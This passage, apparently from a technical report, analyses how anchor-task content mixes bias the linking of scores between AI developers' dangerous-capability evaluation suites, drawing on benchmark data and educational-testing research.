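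Even when neither condition holds, the errors can cancel. An anchor with 30% cyber, 60% autonomy, 10% persuasion and no biology has very different weights from suite Y, but it gives a gap of 0.30 × 10 − 0.60 × 5 = 0, which is correct for Y. The errors cancel only for these models. If developer 1's next models catch up on autonomy and nothing else changes, the anchor will show a gap of 3 points when the true gap on Y's content is 2.

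For the same reason, a mismatch causes bias only when it shifts weight between domains with different gaps. Biology and persuasion both have a gap of zero here, so moving tasks from one to the other has no effect on the link.

The bias can't exceed the share of the anchor that is in the wrong domain times the difference between the largest and smallest domain gaps. The misplaced share is half the sum of the absolute differences between the anchor's domain shares and the suite's. For an anchor with X's mix and a link to suite Y, the misplaced share is (20 + 20 + 25 + 15) / 2 = 40%, and the gaps range from −5 to +10, so the bias is at most 0.40 × 15 = 6 points. The actual bias is 3.25 points. The limit is useful when the comparer has only a rough idea of the gaps.

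A large overall gap still calls for care, for two reasons. First, a uniform lead in ability rarely produces a uniform lead in percentages. In the earlier logistic curve example, the same lead in ability produced a gap of 24 points on moderately difficult tasks but only 3 on very hard ones. If the biology tasks are moderately difficult and the cyber tasks very hard, the domain gaps in the formula will differ by 21 points, even though neither model specialises in either domain.

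The other reason concerns methods more elaborate than mean linking. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance* found that an anchor with appropriate content worked well when the groups were close in ability, but that equating methods gave different results when the groups were far apart. Kolen and Brennan's algebra suggests why. The Tucker and Levine methods each multiply the anchor gap by a factor to put it on the scale of the full test, and the factor is nearly always larger for Levine. In Kolen and Brennan's example, the two methods convert the same anchor gap into 2.03 and 2.71 points on the new form. If the factors stay the same, doubling the anchor gap doubles the difference between the methods.

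Neither method can correct for a content mismatch. Suppose an anchor with X's mix shows a gap of 3.25 points when the true gap on Y's content is zero. Multiplying 3.25 by a positive factor cannot produce zero, and multiplying the zero gap on an anchor with Y's mix cannot produce the 3.25 points that would be correct for X.

### One mix cannot fit two suites

So far each anchor has been right for one suite and wrong for the other. A better mix can't avoid this. For any anchor mix v, the errors against the two suites are

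error against X = Σ v_d δ_d − Σ w_X,d δ_d

error against Y = Σ v_d δ_d − Σ w_Y,d δ_d

Both lines contain the same anchor gap, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

(error against X) − (error against Y) = Σ (w_Y,d − w_X,d) δ_d

The right-hand side, written (w_Y − w_X)·δ for short, depends on the suites and the models but not on the anchor. Unless it is zero, the two errors are different numbers, so they can't both be zero. In the example it equals −0.20 × 10 + 0.25 × (−5) = −3.25 points. Other anchors move both errors up or down together:

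| Anchor's content mix | Gap on the anchor | Error against X | Error against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as X | 3.25 | 0 | +3.25 |
| Same as Y | 0 | −3.25 | 0 |
| 25% from each domain | 1.25 | −2 | +1.25 |
| Cyber only | 10 | +6.75 | +10 |

The two errors are 3.25 points apart in every row, so no mix can eliminate both. A mix halfway between the suites would leave an error of 1.625 points in each direction. The cyber-only anchor, which is roughly what the existing shared tasks would provide, is far worse for both suites than any of the others.

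Lin and colleagues use the "miniature" rule to make the general point that one anchor can't adequately represent two tests that differ in content.

The underlying problem is that converting scores from suite X to suite Y requires a different adjustment for each developer's models, which in equating terms is a failure of population invariance. Developer 1's models average 49% on X and would average 48% on Y, so their X scores should be lowered by 1 point. Developer 2's models average 48% on Y and would average 45.75% on X, so their X scores should be raised by 2.25 points. Mean linking applies a single adjustment to all models. An anchor with Y's mix gives the adjustment that is right for developer 1's models, and an anchor with X's mix gives the one that is right for developer 2's.

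The same failure occurs in a simulation with no anchor. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans, Lin and colleagues, 2014) uses data from an earlier study by Lin and Dorans in which every simulated test-taker took both tests. Test X had four questions on one subject for every question on a second, and one version of test Y had the opposite ratio. There were three groups of test-takers. In standard deviations of ability, the lowest group averaged 0 in both subjects, the highest 0.30 in both, and the middle 0.15 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

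When the two abilities were highly correlated, the links from the lowest and highest groups were very close to each other, even though those groups are furthest apart, and the link from the middle group was noticeably different. The highest group leads the lowest by 0.30 standard deviations in both subjects, so shifting 60% of the weight from one subject to the other does not change its lead (0.60 × 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.30 = 0). The middle group leads the lowest by 0.25 in one subject and 0.15 in the other, so the same shift changes its lead by 0.06 standard deviations (0.60 × 0.25 − 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.06).

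When both tests had the same 4:1 ratio, the links agreed across all three groups, apart from slight deviations where the tests differed in difficulty. This held whether the correlation between the abilities was 0.95 or 0.50. Two suites that cover several quite different skills can therefore still be linked, as long as they cover those skills in the same proportions.

### More anchor tasks in the same mix

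A longer anchor reduces random error, meaning the part of the anchor gap that depends on which particular tasks happened to be in the block. Suppose the gap varies from task to task within each domain with a standard deviation of 20 points. With n anchor tasks in fixed proportions, the standard error of the anchor gap is then 20/√n. For an anchor with X's mix and a link to suite Y, the errors look like this (the last column is the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and the squared bias):

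| Anchor tasks | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 3.25 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.25 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 3.25 | 3.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.3 |

Increasing the number of tasks, n, from 25 to 100 is worth the effort, but increasing it from 400 to 1,600 achieves almost nothing because n doesn't appear in the bias formula.

The longer anchor can even be more misleading. With 25 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points on either side of the estimate, so it will usually include the true gap of zero. With 400 tasks, it extends only 2 points on either side of an estimate of around 3.25, so it will usually exclude zero.

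The standard errors that testing programs calculate don't cover this kind of error. Moses explains that programs usually treat the tests and their questions as fixed, so the standard errors measure only how much the link would vary with a different sample of test-takers. They would be the same size for a well-matched anchor and a badly matched one if the scores were equally variable. Kolen notes that random error is fairly easy to quantify, but systematic error, including the effect of an unrepresentative anchor, is much harder to estimate.

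The usual rule on anchor length doesn't prevent a mismatch either. Moses reports a long-standing recommendation of at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, and a block of 20 cyber tasks would satisfy the first part. A longer anchor does leave room to correct the mix of domains, which is partly why Kolen recommends long anchors. If a cyber-only block of 40 tasks grows to 100, the 60 new tasks should come from the other domains.

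Bias also builds up faster than random error when a developer revises its suite and links each version to the one before. Over three links, independent standard errors of 2 points per link combine to about 3.5 points, while an upward bias of 3.25 points per link adds up to 9.75 points.

### The same problem in the slope

Mean linking moves every score by the same amount. Linear linking also allows for differences in spread by multiplying a model's distance from the average on X by the slope S_Y/S_X, where S_X and S_Y are the standard deviations of scores on the two suites. A content mismatch can distort this slope even if the average is right.

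The spread of a total score depends on the weights too. If Cov(d, e) is the covariance between scores in domains d and e, the variance of a total with weights w is

S² = Σ_d Σ_e w_d w_e Cov(d, e)

Dorans and colleagues derive the slope as the ratio of two such spreads, one computed with each test's weights. If the weights are identical, the spreads are equal and the slope is exactly 1, regardless of how the abilities are correlated. Otherwise, the slope depends on which domains the group varies in most.

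To extend the example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points in biology and persuasion for both developers, and the correlation between any two domains is 0.5. Developer 1's models have a standard deviation of 20 points in cyber and 12 in autonomy, while developer 2's have 12 in cyber and 20 in autonomy.

| | Spread with X's weights | Spread with Y's weights | Correct slope from X to Y |
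|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1's models | 10.1 | 8.6 | 0.85 |
| Developer 2's models | 8.0 | 10.4 | 1.30 |

Again there are two correct answers, and the anchor's mix determines which one the comparer gets. In chained linking, the slope is the product of two steps, from X to the anchor among developer 1's models and from the anchor to Y among developer 2's:

slope = (S_A1 / S_X1) × (S_Y2 / S_A2)

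This equals the correct slope for developer 1's models, S_Y1/S_X1, only if S_A1/S_A2 = S_Y1/S_Y2. Mean linking works only if the anchor reproduces the difference between the two groups' averages on Y, and linear linking also requires it to reproduce the ratio between their spreads. Ignoring measurement error, an anchor with Y's mix does this and gives 0.85. An anchor with X's mix gives 1.30.

For a developer 1 model that scores 20 points above average on X, the correct slope predicts a score 17 points above average on Y, and the wrong one predicts 26. The error from using the wrong slope is zero for an average model and grows with distance from the average. It is therefore largest for exceptionally strong models, which are the most likely to be near a safety threshold.

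## Finding out whether developers' models differ by domain

A badly mixed anchor block causes bias only if developer 1's models lead by different amounts in different domains. Published evidence indicates that a single number predicts most benchmark scores, but also that each developer's models have recognisable strengths. Both findings can hold because the single number mostly separates old models from new ones, while a link between hazard suites usually compares models released at about the same time.

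### The case for one dominant ability

Ho and colleagues checked how well their single capability number per model reproduces the benchmark scores. The fit accounts for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. That's impressive for such a simple method, but the errors are sizeable. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a fit that accounts for 81% of the variance typically misses by about 9 points (20 × √0.19), nearly as much as the largest domain gap in the earlier worked example.

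*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) contains a factor analysis, a search for a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores. Across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. In the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the first component captures about half the variance. It gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. Epoch had to fill in many missing scores, using the five most similar models for each. A score estimated from similar models won't show a strength those models lack, so this may hide some specialisation.

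The benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The effect of subject is less clear. In its summary, Epoch gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as maths or coding) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In its description of the method, it swaps the two figures and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17. The summary's order is more plausible, and the difference is modest either way.

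### Why a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations

A model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2025 on practically everything. A dataset that includes models from both years will show high correlations between domains, even if models from the same year have very different strengths.

Suppose a model's score in each domain is its general level plus a part specific to that domain, and the specific parts vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between scores in two domains is then the variance of the general level divided by the total variance.

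| | Models from six years | This year's frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general level | 20 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of domain-specific part | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation between two domains | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Variance on the first component | 97% | 63% |
| Typical difference between two models' gaps in the two domains | 10 points | 10 points |

The models are equally specialised in both columns, but the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.26 because the frontier models are closer together in general level. The bias in a link depends on the last row, which is the same in both columns. A correlation of 0.94 across six years of models is therefore no reason to think that two current developers have even gaps.

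The real datasets have this problem. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size. By contrast, the ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. General capability can explain little of the difference in results among models that close together.

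Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the periods. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have become more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. A similar drop also occurs in the invented example, where specialisation does not change.

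### Profiles that follow the developer

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is more relevant to linking. It gives positive weight to benchmarks on which a model carries out long tasks with a computer, and negative weight to several vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Its size is only borderline significant compared with random data, but random noise would not be expected to sort the models by company.

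The errors in Ho and colleagues' fit show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its capability number predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

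Epoch AI has since built separate indices for single domains. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how they keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in one domain. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on maths like a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this method to Anthropic's models. Their advantage in software engineering has lasted through most generations, but their shortfall in maths may be closing, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have maths indices within a point of their general ones. An estimate of a developer's profile can therefore go out of date within a few releases.

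Epoch scales each domain index to rise at the same pace as the general one, so the indices can't show whether AI as a whole has advanced faster in cyber than in maths. This doesn't matter for linking, because an advance that both developers share cancels out of the domain gap.

The Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI's index for cyber skills, gives only limited evidence that developers' models differ by domain. In June 2026 Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap. Showing that Mythos Preview is unusually good at cyber for its general level would also require a comparison with other domains, because a model that was 7 months ahead in every domain would have the same lead in cyber.

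It also matters why scores in different domains rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only increase that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world, a developer that invested heavily in cyber could open up a large cyber gap with its next model, so a comparer couldn't assume that gaps between developers will stay similar across domains. Epoch treats Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world.

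### What happens when several models take the same tasks

The most direct evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests different developers' models itself. The next table shows how far two Anthropic models lead or trail OpenAI's GPT-5.5, calculated from the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The figures in brackets are standard errors, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

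| Domain | Benchmark | Mythos Preview minus GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 minus GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | +16.5 (1.6) | −2.6 (1.6) |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | −4.9 (3.9) | −22.1 (4.0) |
| Software | PortBench | +2.1 (3.6) | −17.3 (4.8) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | +8.6 (2.3) | +6.1 (2.3) |
| Science | FrontierScience | +4.0 (4.0) | +0.5 (4.1) |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | −2.6 (2.3) | −4.6 (2.5) |
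| Mathematics | Mean of three contests | −1.0 (1.3) | −1.7 (0.9) |

On domain averages, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about 6 points in cyber and 5 in software, and is roughly level with it in science and maths. Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 by about 12 points in cyber, 6 in software and 2 in both science and maths. So two models from the same developer differ from GPT-5.5 in opposite directions in cyber and software.

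Differences in a single general ability could explain much of this unevenness. If Mythos Preview is generally somewhat better than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 somewhat worse, the gaps will be widest on benchmarks where scores are well below the maximum and will almost disappear in maths, where all three models score at least 95%. But the comparer still can't ignore the unevenness, because mean linking uses percentages and the bias is the same whether the cause is specialisation or a ceiling on scores.

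The two cyber benchmarks are harder to reconcile with a single ability. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn a known weakness in a browser component into an attack, with credit for partial progress. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking challenges. Mythos Preview's score relative to GPT-5.5 is 21 points higher on ExploitBench than on CTF-Archive, with a standard error of about 4, and Opus 4.8's is 20 points higher. These similar gaps suggest a difference between the developers, but both comparisons use GPT-5.5, so the gaps could also reflect a peculiarity of that model.

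Not every pair of models differs this much. CAISI (2026) rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 overall and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749, on a scale where GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The first two have very similar profiles. They tie on CTF-Archive and FrontierScience, and DeepSeek's model leads by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified, by 3 on both PortBench and GPQA Diamond, and by about 5 in maths. The CTF-Archive tie is weaker evidence than the other results, because CAISI used a one-ability model to estimate DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. An anchor with the wrong mix of these domains would cause little bias for this pair.

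The same DeepSeek model trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive but by only 2 in maths, so how far behind it appears depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. It was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported. On CAISI's own set, which was chosen in advance and includes non-public tasks, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. Contamination (public test questions that end up in the training data) could explain part of this discrepancy, so it may not come entirely from differences in content.

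### A model with four abilities

If one number isn't enough to describe ability, the next step is to fit several. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index gives every test-taker four ability scores. Its creators named them fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering (mostly older benchmarks).

The four-ability model predicts left-out scores much better than a one-ability version does, with an advantage of about 1,000 on a cross-validation measure and an uncertainty of 33. Some of that gain probably comes from separating people from machines, because the dataset also includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. People find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. This part of the gain has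 no bearing on whether Anthropic's models differ from OpenAI's.

The model also needed two extra assumptions to produce a consistent set of abilities. Only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and repeated runs without the assumptions produced different sets. The first assumption is that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones at everything. The second, a softer one, is that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the one before. With both assumptions, the runs agreed on the four abilities, although four of the ten runs still placed the human groups and some older AI models differently.

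The second assumption matters for linking because it pushes the estimates for every developer's models upwards in all four abilities at once. If a new model got better at cyber and worse at science but had few scores, the fit would tend to hide the decline in science. The four-ability model is good evidence that a single number misses some differences in ability, but it isn't precise enough to provide the domain gaps for a particular link.

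### Unevenness inside a domain

The CAISI results suggest that the choice of tasks within a domain can matter more than the choice of domains. Suppose cyber makes up 30% of both the suite and the anchor, but the suite's cyber tasks are half like ExploitBench and half like CTF-Archive, while the anchor's are all like ExploitBench. The cyber gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would then be 16.5 points on the anchor and 5.8 on the suite. This adds 0.30 × 10.7 = 3.2 points of bias even though the domain weights match.

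A model's skill at finding vulnerabilities may also differ from its skill at exploiting them. The evidence on how good Mythos Preview is at finding them is ambiguous. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after companies gained access to the model. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding. The model found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

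Models show similar differences within the domain that the content table calls biology. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. All three DeepSeek models had higher ability estimates in biology than in chemistry, while three of the four Claude models had higher estimates in chemistry. GPT-5.5 answered 88.2% of the biology questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 78.4%, a gap of 9.8 points, compared with a gap of 0.9 points in chemistry. An anchor made only of biology questions would therefore badly misrepresent a suite that was half chemistry.

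Part of the biology gap may come from blocked replies rather than a lack of knowledge. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer, and in another part of their study, Opus 4.8's service returned empty replies in 78.6% of turns, probably because of a filter. If the filter also blocked some biology questions, the model's score understates its knowledge of biology.

FUSE measures two other things besides knowledge. Its defence score records how well a model resists a user who pushes for dangerous help over five rounds, and its harm score records how usable the dangerous content is when the model does comply. Across the 12 models, the rank correlations are:

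| | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.557 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and harm | 0.469 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Defence and harm | 0.326 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

With 12 models, the intervals are so wide that the true correlations could be close to zero or very strong, and none of the three is significant after correction for multiple tests. Individual cases are more informative. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly equal in knowledge but almost 30 points apart in defence, although the filter also contributes to that difference. Two suites can both label their tasks "biology" but measure very different things if one scores refusals and the other scores knowledge.

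### Persuasion

These datasets help least with persuasion. CAISI's evaluations don't cover it, and the four-ability model doesn't include it. Persuasive skill might rise with general capability, in which case a general index would predict the gap between two developers' models fairly well. Or it might depend mainly on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. A developer's choices at that stage could then create a gap that no general index would predict.

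Anthropic's influence-campaign test can't separate the effects of capability and post-training, because its three models, all from one developer, had different safety training. A better test would be to post-train one base model in two ways and give both versions the same persuasion tasks. Repeating this with a larger base model would show whether capability or post-training matters more.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence on traits that depend heavily on post-training. It analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Two of the three, truthfulness and strictness in refusing requests, were almost uncorrelated (0.01). These benchmarks measure how models behave, not how well they can persuade. But a persuasion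 task usually requires the model to go along with a manipulative request, so a strict model may score low however skilled it is.

Until better evidence is available, the comparer should treat the persuasion gap as unknown, not as zero. In the earlier worked example, persuasion makes up 5% of suite X and 20% of suite Y. If the gap could be as large as 20 points in either direction, using an anchor with X's mix to link to Y could introduce as much as 3 points of bias (0.15 × 20) from persuasion alone.

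### Estimating the gaps from common tasks

Most of this evidence comes from general benchmarks in coding, maths and science rather than from hazard suites. It gives good reason to expect that the gaps between some developers' models vary by domain, but it can't be used to work out how large the gap is on two particular suites' autonomy or biology tasks. Whoever makes the comparison has to estimate that from a pilot in which both developers' models attempt the same tasks.

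1. Choose pilot tasks from every domain. Spread them over the different skills in the domain, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and avoid tasks that nearly all the models solve or nearly all fail.
2. Run every model under the same conditions. CAISI's practice is a good guide: it controls the computing budget and the scaffold, and it ran the American models in its GLM-5.2 comparison with their system-level safeguards off, so that filters wouldn't lower the scores.
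3. For each task, subtract the average success rate of developer 2's models from that of developer 1's. The mean of these differences within a domain is the estimate of the domain gap δ_d. Its standard error, SE_d, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.
4. Put the gaps into the bias formula, together with the content mixes of the proposed anchor and the suite. If the estimates for different domains come from separate tasks, the standard error of the bias is √(Σ (v_d − w_Y,d)² SE_d²).
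5. Repeat the calculation with each model left out in turn.

Comparing the two developers' models task by task in step 3 usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing two separate averages, because a task that is hard for one developer's models tends to be hard for the other's too, and the shared difficulty cancels out.

For example, the earlier anchor with X's mix, when linked to suite Y, has domain shares that are off by +20, +20, −25 and −15 percentage points, and its bias is 3.25 points. Suppose the pilot estimates the gaps exactly, and the differences in step 3 have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 pilot tasks per domain, the standard error is 2 points for each gap and 0.8 points for the bias, so the 95% interval for the bias runs from about 1.7 to 4.8 points. With 25 tasks per domain, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 6.4 points, which is too wide to distinguish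 a trivial bias from a serious one.

This calculation treats the tasks as independent samples from their domain, which they often aren't. All 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are in the same JavaScript engine, V8, so a model with good knowledge of V8 will do better on all of them. The remedy is to draw whole groups of related tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the bias, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results is a 90% interval. Epoch AI does something similar for its domain indices, resampling each model's benchmark results within the domain. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, because resampling two groups can produce only three different combinations.

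Step 5 covers a separate uncertainty, which comes from the choice of models. On ExploitBench, the two Anthropic models lead GPT-5.5 by about 7 points on average. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic trails by 2.6 points, and without Opus 4.8 its lead grows to 16.5. If the link concerns exactly these models, the average of 7 is the right figure and only the sampling of tasks adds error. If the link is also meant to apply to the developers' next models, the range from −2.6 to 16.5 better indicates how far the gap could move, and the pilot needs repeating when those models come out.

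## How much mismatch matters: evidence from educational testing

Researchers in educational testing have experimented with mismatched anchors since the 1980s. Some found that an anchor's content mattered more than its length, while others found that content hardly mattered. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the groups they compared. A mismatched anchor does no harm when one group leads by the same amount in every content area, and in some of these studies neither group led at all.

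### Two examinations in which content mattered

The classic experiment is Klein and Jarjoura's *The Importance of Content Representation for Common-Item Equating with Nonrandom Groups* (1985), summarised in Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker's *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints* (2015). Klein and Jarjoura used the Tucker method to link forms of an examination with six "tightly defined" content areas. Matching the anchor's content mix to the examination's mattered more for accuracy than having more questions in the anchor.

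This result depends on the "nonrandom groups" in the title. People were not assigned to the forms at random, so one group could be stronger in some of the six areas and weaker in others. Adding questions in the wrong mix then reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

Yang (1997), in *The Effects of Content Homogeneity and Equating Method*, reached a similar conclusion with an examination for medical professionals in training. The examination covered 23 content areas, and its two forms had 145 questions in common. Yang drew four shorter tests from it, each with two forms and an anchor. For one test, Yang sampled the questions at random. Another gave every area equal weight, a third kept the areas in proportion, and the fourth used only three areas. Yang linked each pair of forms by four methods: Tucker, the equipercentile method (which matches scores that have the same percentile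 rank), and two methods that use IRT.

Yang used each person's score on all 145 common questions as a stand-in for their true score. Every method came closer to this standard when the anchor represented the test's content better and when the whole test had more uniform content. The choice of method made little difference.

This supports Klein and Jarjoura, but less firmly than it seems. Yang measured accuracy by the correlation between the linked scores and the standard. A correlation doesn't change if every linked score is 3 points too high, so this measure can miss the kind of error that a mismatched anchor causes in mean linking. The anchors also differed in length, and Yang warns that the effects of length and content may be mixed up.

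Yang's anchors were also unusually long. Most of the short forms had more anchor questions than unshared ones, which limits how far an anchor's mix can stray from the test's. If the anchor makes up a share s of a suite, and u_d is domain d's share of the unshared tasks, then w_d = s × v_d + (1 − s) × u_d. The mismatch is therefore

v_d − w_d = (1 − s)(v_d − u_d)

Suppose cyber makes up 70% of the anchor and 40% of the unshared tasks. If the anchor is 60% of the suite, cyber's share of the anchor exceeds its share of the whole suite by 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. If the anchor is 10% of the suite, the gap is 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. Yang's differences between anchors would probably have been larger with shorter anchors, and developers who share a tenth of their tasks are much less protected from this mismatch than Yang's examinees were.

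### An experiment with random halves

Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker studied whether a testing program short of suitable questions could do without a proportional anchor. They used four licensing and certification exams with 35 to 100 questions, 4 to 11 content domains and 824 to 1,649 candidates. For each exam, they randomly split people who had answered the same form into two halves, then linked the halves' scores as if they came from different forms. Since the form was the same, a perfect link would have left every score unchanged.

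They tried seven anchor blocks on each exam. Some were roughly proportional to the exam's content, some slightly less so, and some came from a single domain (or two, in one case where a domain had too few questions). The table gives the Tucker method's average error across the score scale, in points, averaged over the four exams.

| Content of the anchor block | 15% of the exam | 25% of the exam | 50% of the exam |
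|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.66 | 0.85 | not tried |
| Close to proportional | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| One domain | 0.47 | 0.66 | not tried |

The one-domain blocks did slightly better than the proportional blocks of the same length, presumably by luck. At the pass mark, every block came within half a point of the right answer. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker also linked the halves with an IRT method, and again no type of block was clearly best.

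Random halves of one group have domain gaps only by chance. In these exams, their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. With every δ_d close to zero, the bias formula gives nearly zero for any anchor, so the errors in the table are nearly all random. The block with half the questions did best because it was the longest. The experiment measures random error well, but it could hardly have detected content bias.

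Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker limit their conclusion to exams that are unidimensional, meaning that one dominant ability determines performance, and to groups of about equal ability. They call for more research before anyone relies on unrepresentative anchors. They also suggest that a multidimensional exam might have confirmed Klein and Jarjoura's finding. With random halves it probably wouldn't have, because even an exam that was half surgery and half tax law would show no content bias if chance alone decided who was in which group.

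It is also unsafe to drop the content rule just because a test looks unidimensional. In the simulation by Dorans and colleagues, the group with an uneven lead needed a different link even when the two abilities had a correlation of 0.95, which most analyses would treat as a single ability. The correlation describes how scores vary within a group, but the bias depends on the difference between the two groups' averages. If every model from one developer scored 10 points higher on cyber, the cyber gap would grow by 10 points, while the correlations among that developer's models would stay the same.

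### Content and question format in simulations

The strongest apparent evidence that content doesn't matter comes from *Mixed-Format Test Equating*, a University of Maryland dissertation (Cao, 2008). Cao simulated a test with 48 multiple-choice questions worth one point each and 6 written-answer questions worth up to four points each. The questions were split evenly between two content areas. The anchor had 18 questions, and Cao varied whether it matched the test in content, format and statistical characteristics. The linking method was concurrent calibration, which fits one IRT model to both groups' answers at once. The model assumed a single ability, although the simulated test often depended on several.

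The difference in ability between the groups had the largest effect, and equally able groups always gave more accurate results. The anchor's content made very little difference, whether the correlation between the two areas was 0.90 or 0.75.

If a simulated group leads by the same amount in both areas, an anchor could come entirely from one area without causing content bias. High correlations also limit how uneven a lead can become when groups differ through selection. Suppose one group is chosen for skill in the first area and leads there by 0.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.75, it will lead by about 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 in the second area. An anchor drawn only from the first area has half its weight in the wrong area, so the bias is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.375), or about 0.06 standard deviations. That would be hard to notice among the other errors in a simulation.

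A developer that trains heavily on cyber tasks can widen the gap between its models and other developers' models in that domain while leaving the gaps in other domains almost unchanged. A high correlation between domains therefore doesn't limit how much these gaps can differ, as it would if the groups of models had been selected from one population. This makes Cao's result on content weak evidence about hazard suites.

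The results on format are more relevant. Performance on each simulated question depended partly on its content area and partly on a skill specific to its format, and the two format skills were unrelated. The format skill accounted for about 3% of a question's power to separate strong from weak test-takers in one version of the test, and about 33% in another (the squared sines of the 10° and 35° angles that Cao set). As format became more important, an anchor with only multiple-choice questions began to cause significant errors, especially when the groups were unequal.

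Earlier studies had similar results. Liao, in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, reports that Tate (2000) found a large bias with a multiple-choice anchor when the correlation between the two formats was 0.60. According to Cao's review, a multiple-choice anchor was satisfactory in Tate's simulation when the test was unidimensional, but an anchor with both formats in proportion worked better when the test was not. Cao also describes a simulation by Kirkpatrick (2005) with correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 between formats. Whether the anchor contained a written-answer question mattered more as the correlation fell.

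Sykes and colleagues (2002) used real data from a state mathematics test that, according to Cao, had two dimensions. Anchors that drew on both dimensions about equally led to smaller errors than anchors that drew mainly on one. But the researchers had no true answer to compare with, so they treated the result from one of the balanced anchors as correct. This favors the other balanced anchor, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

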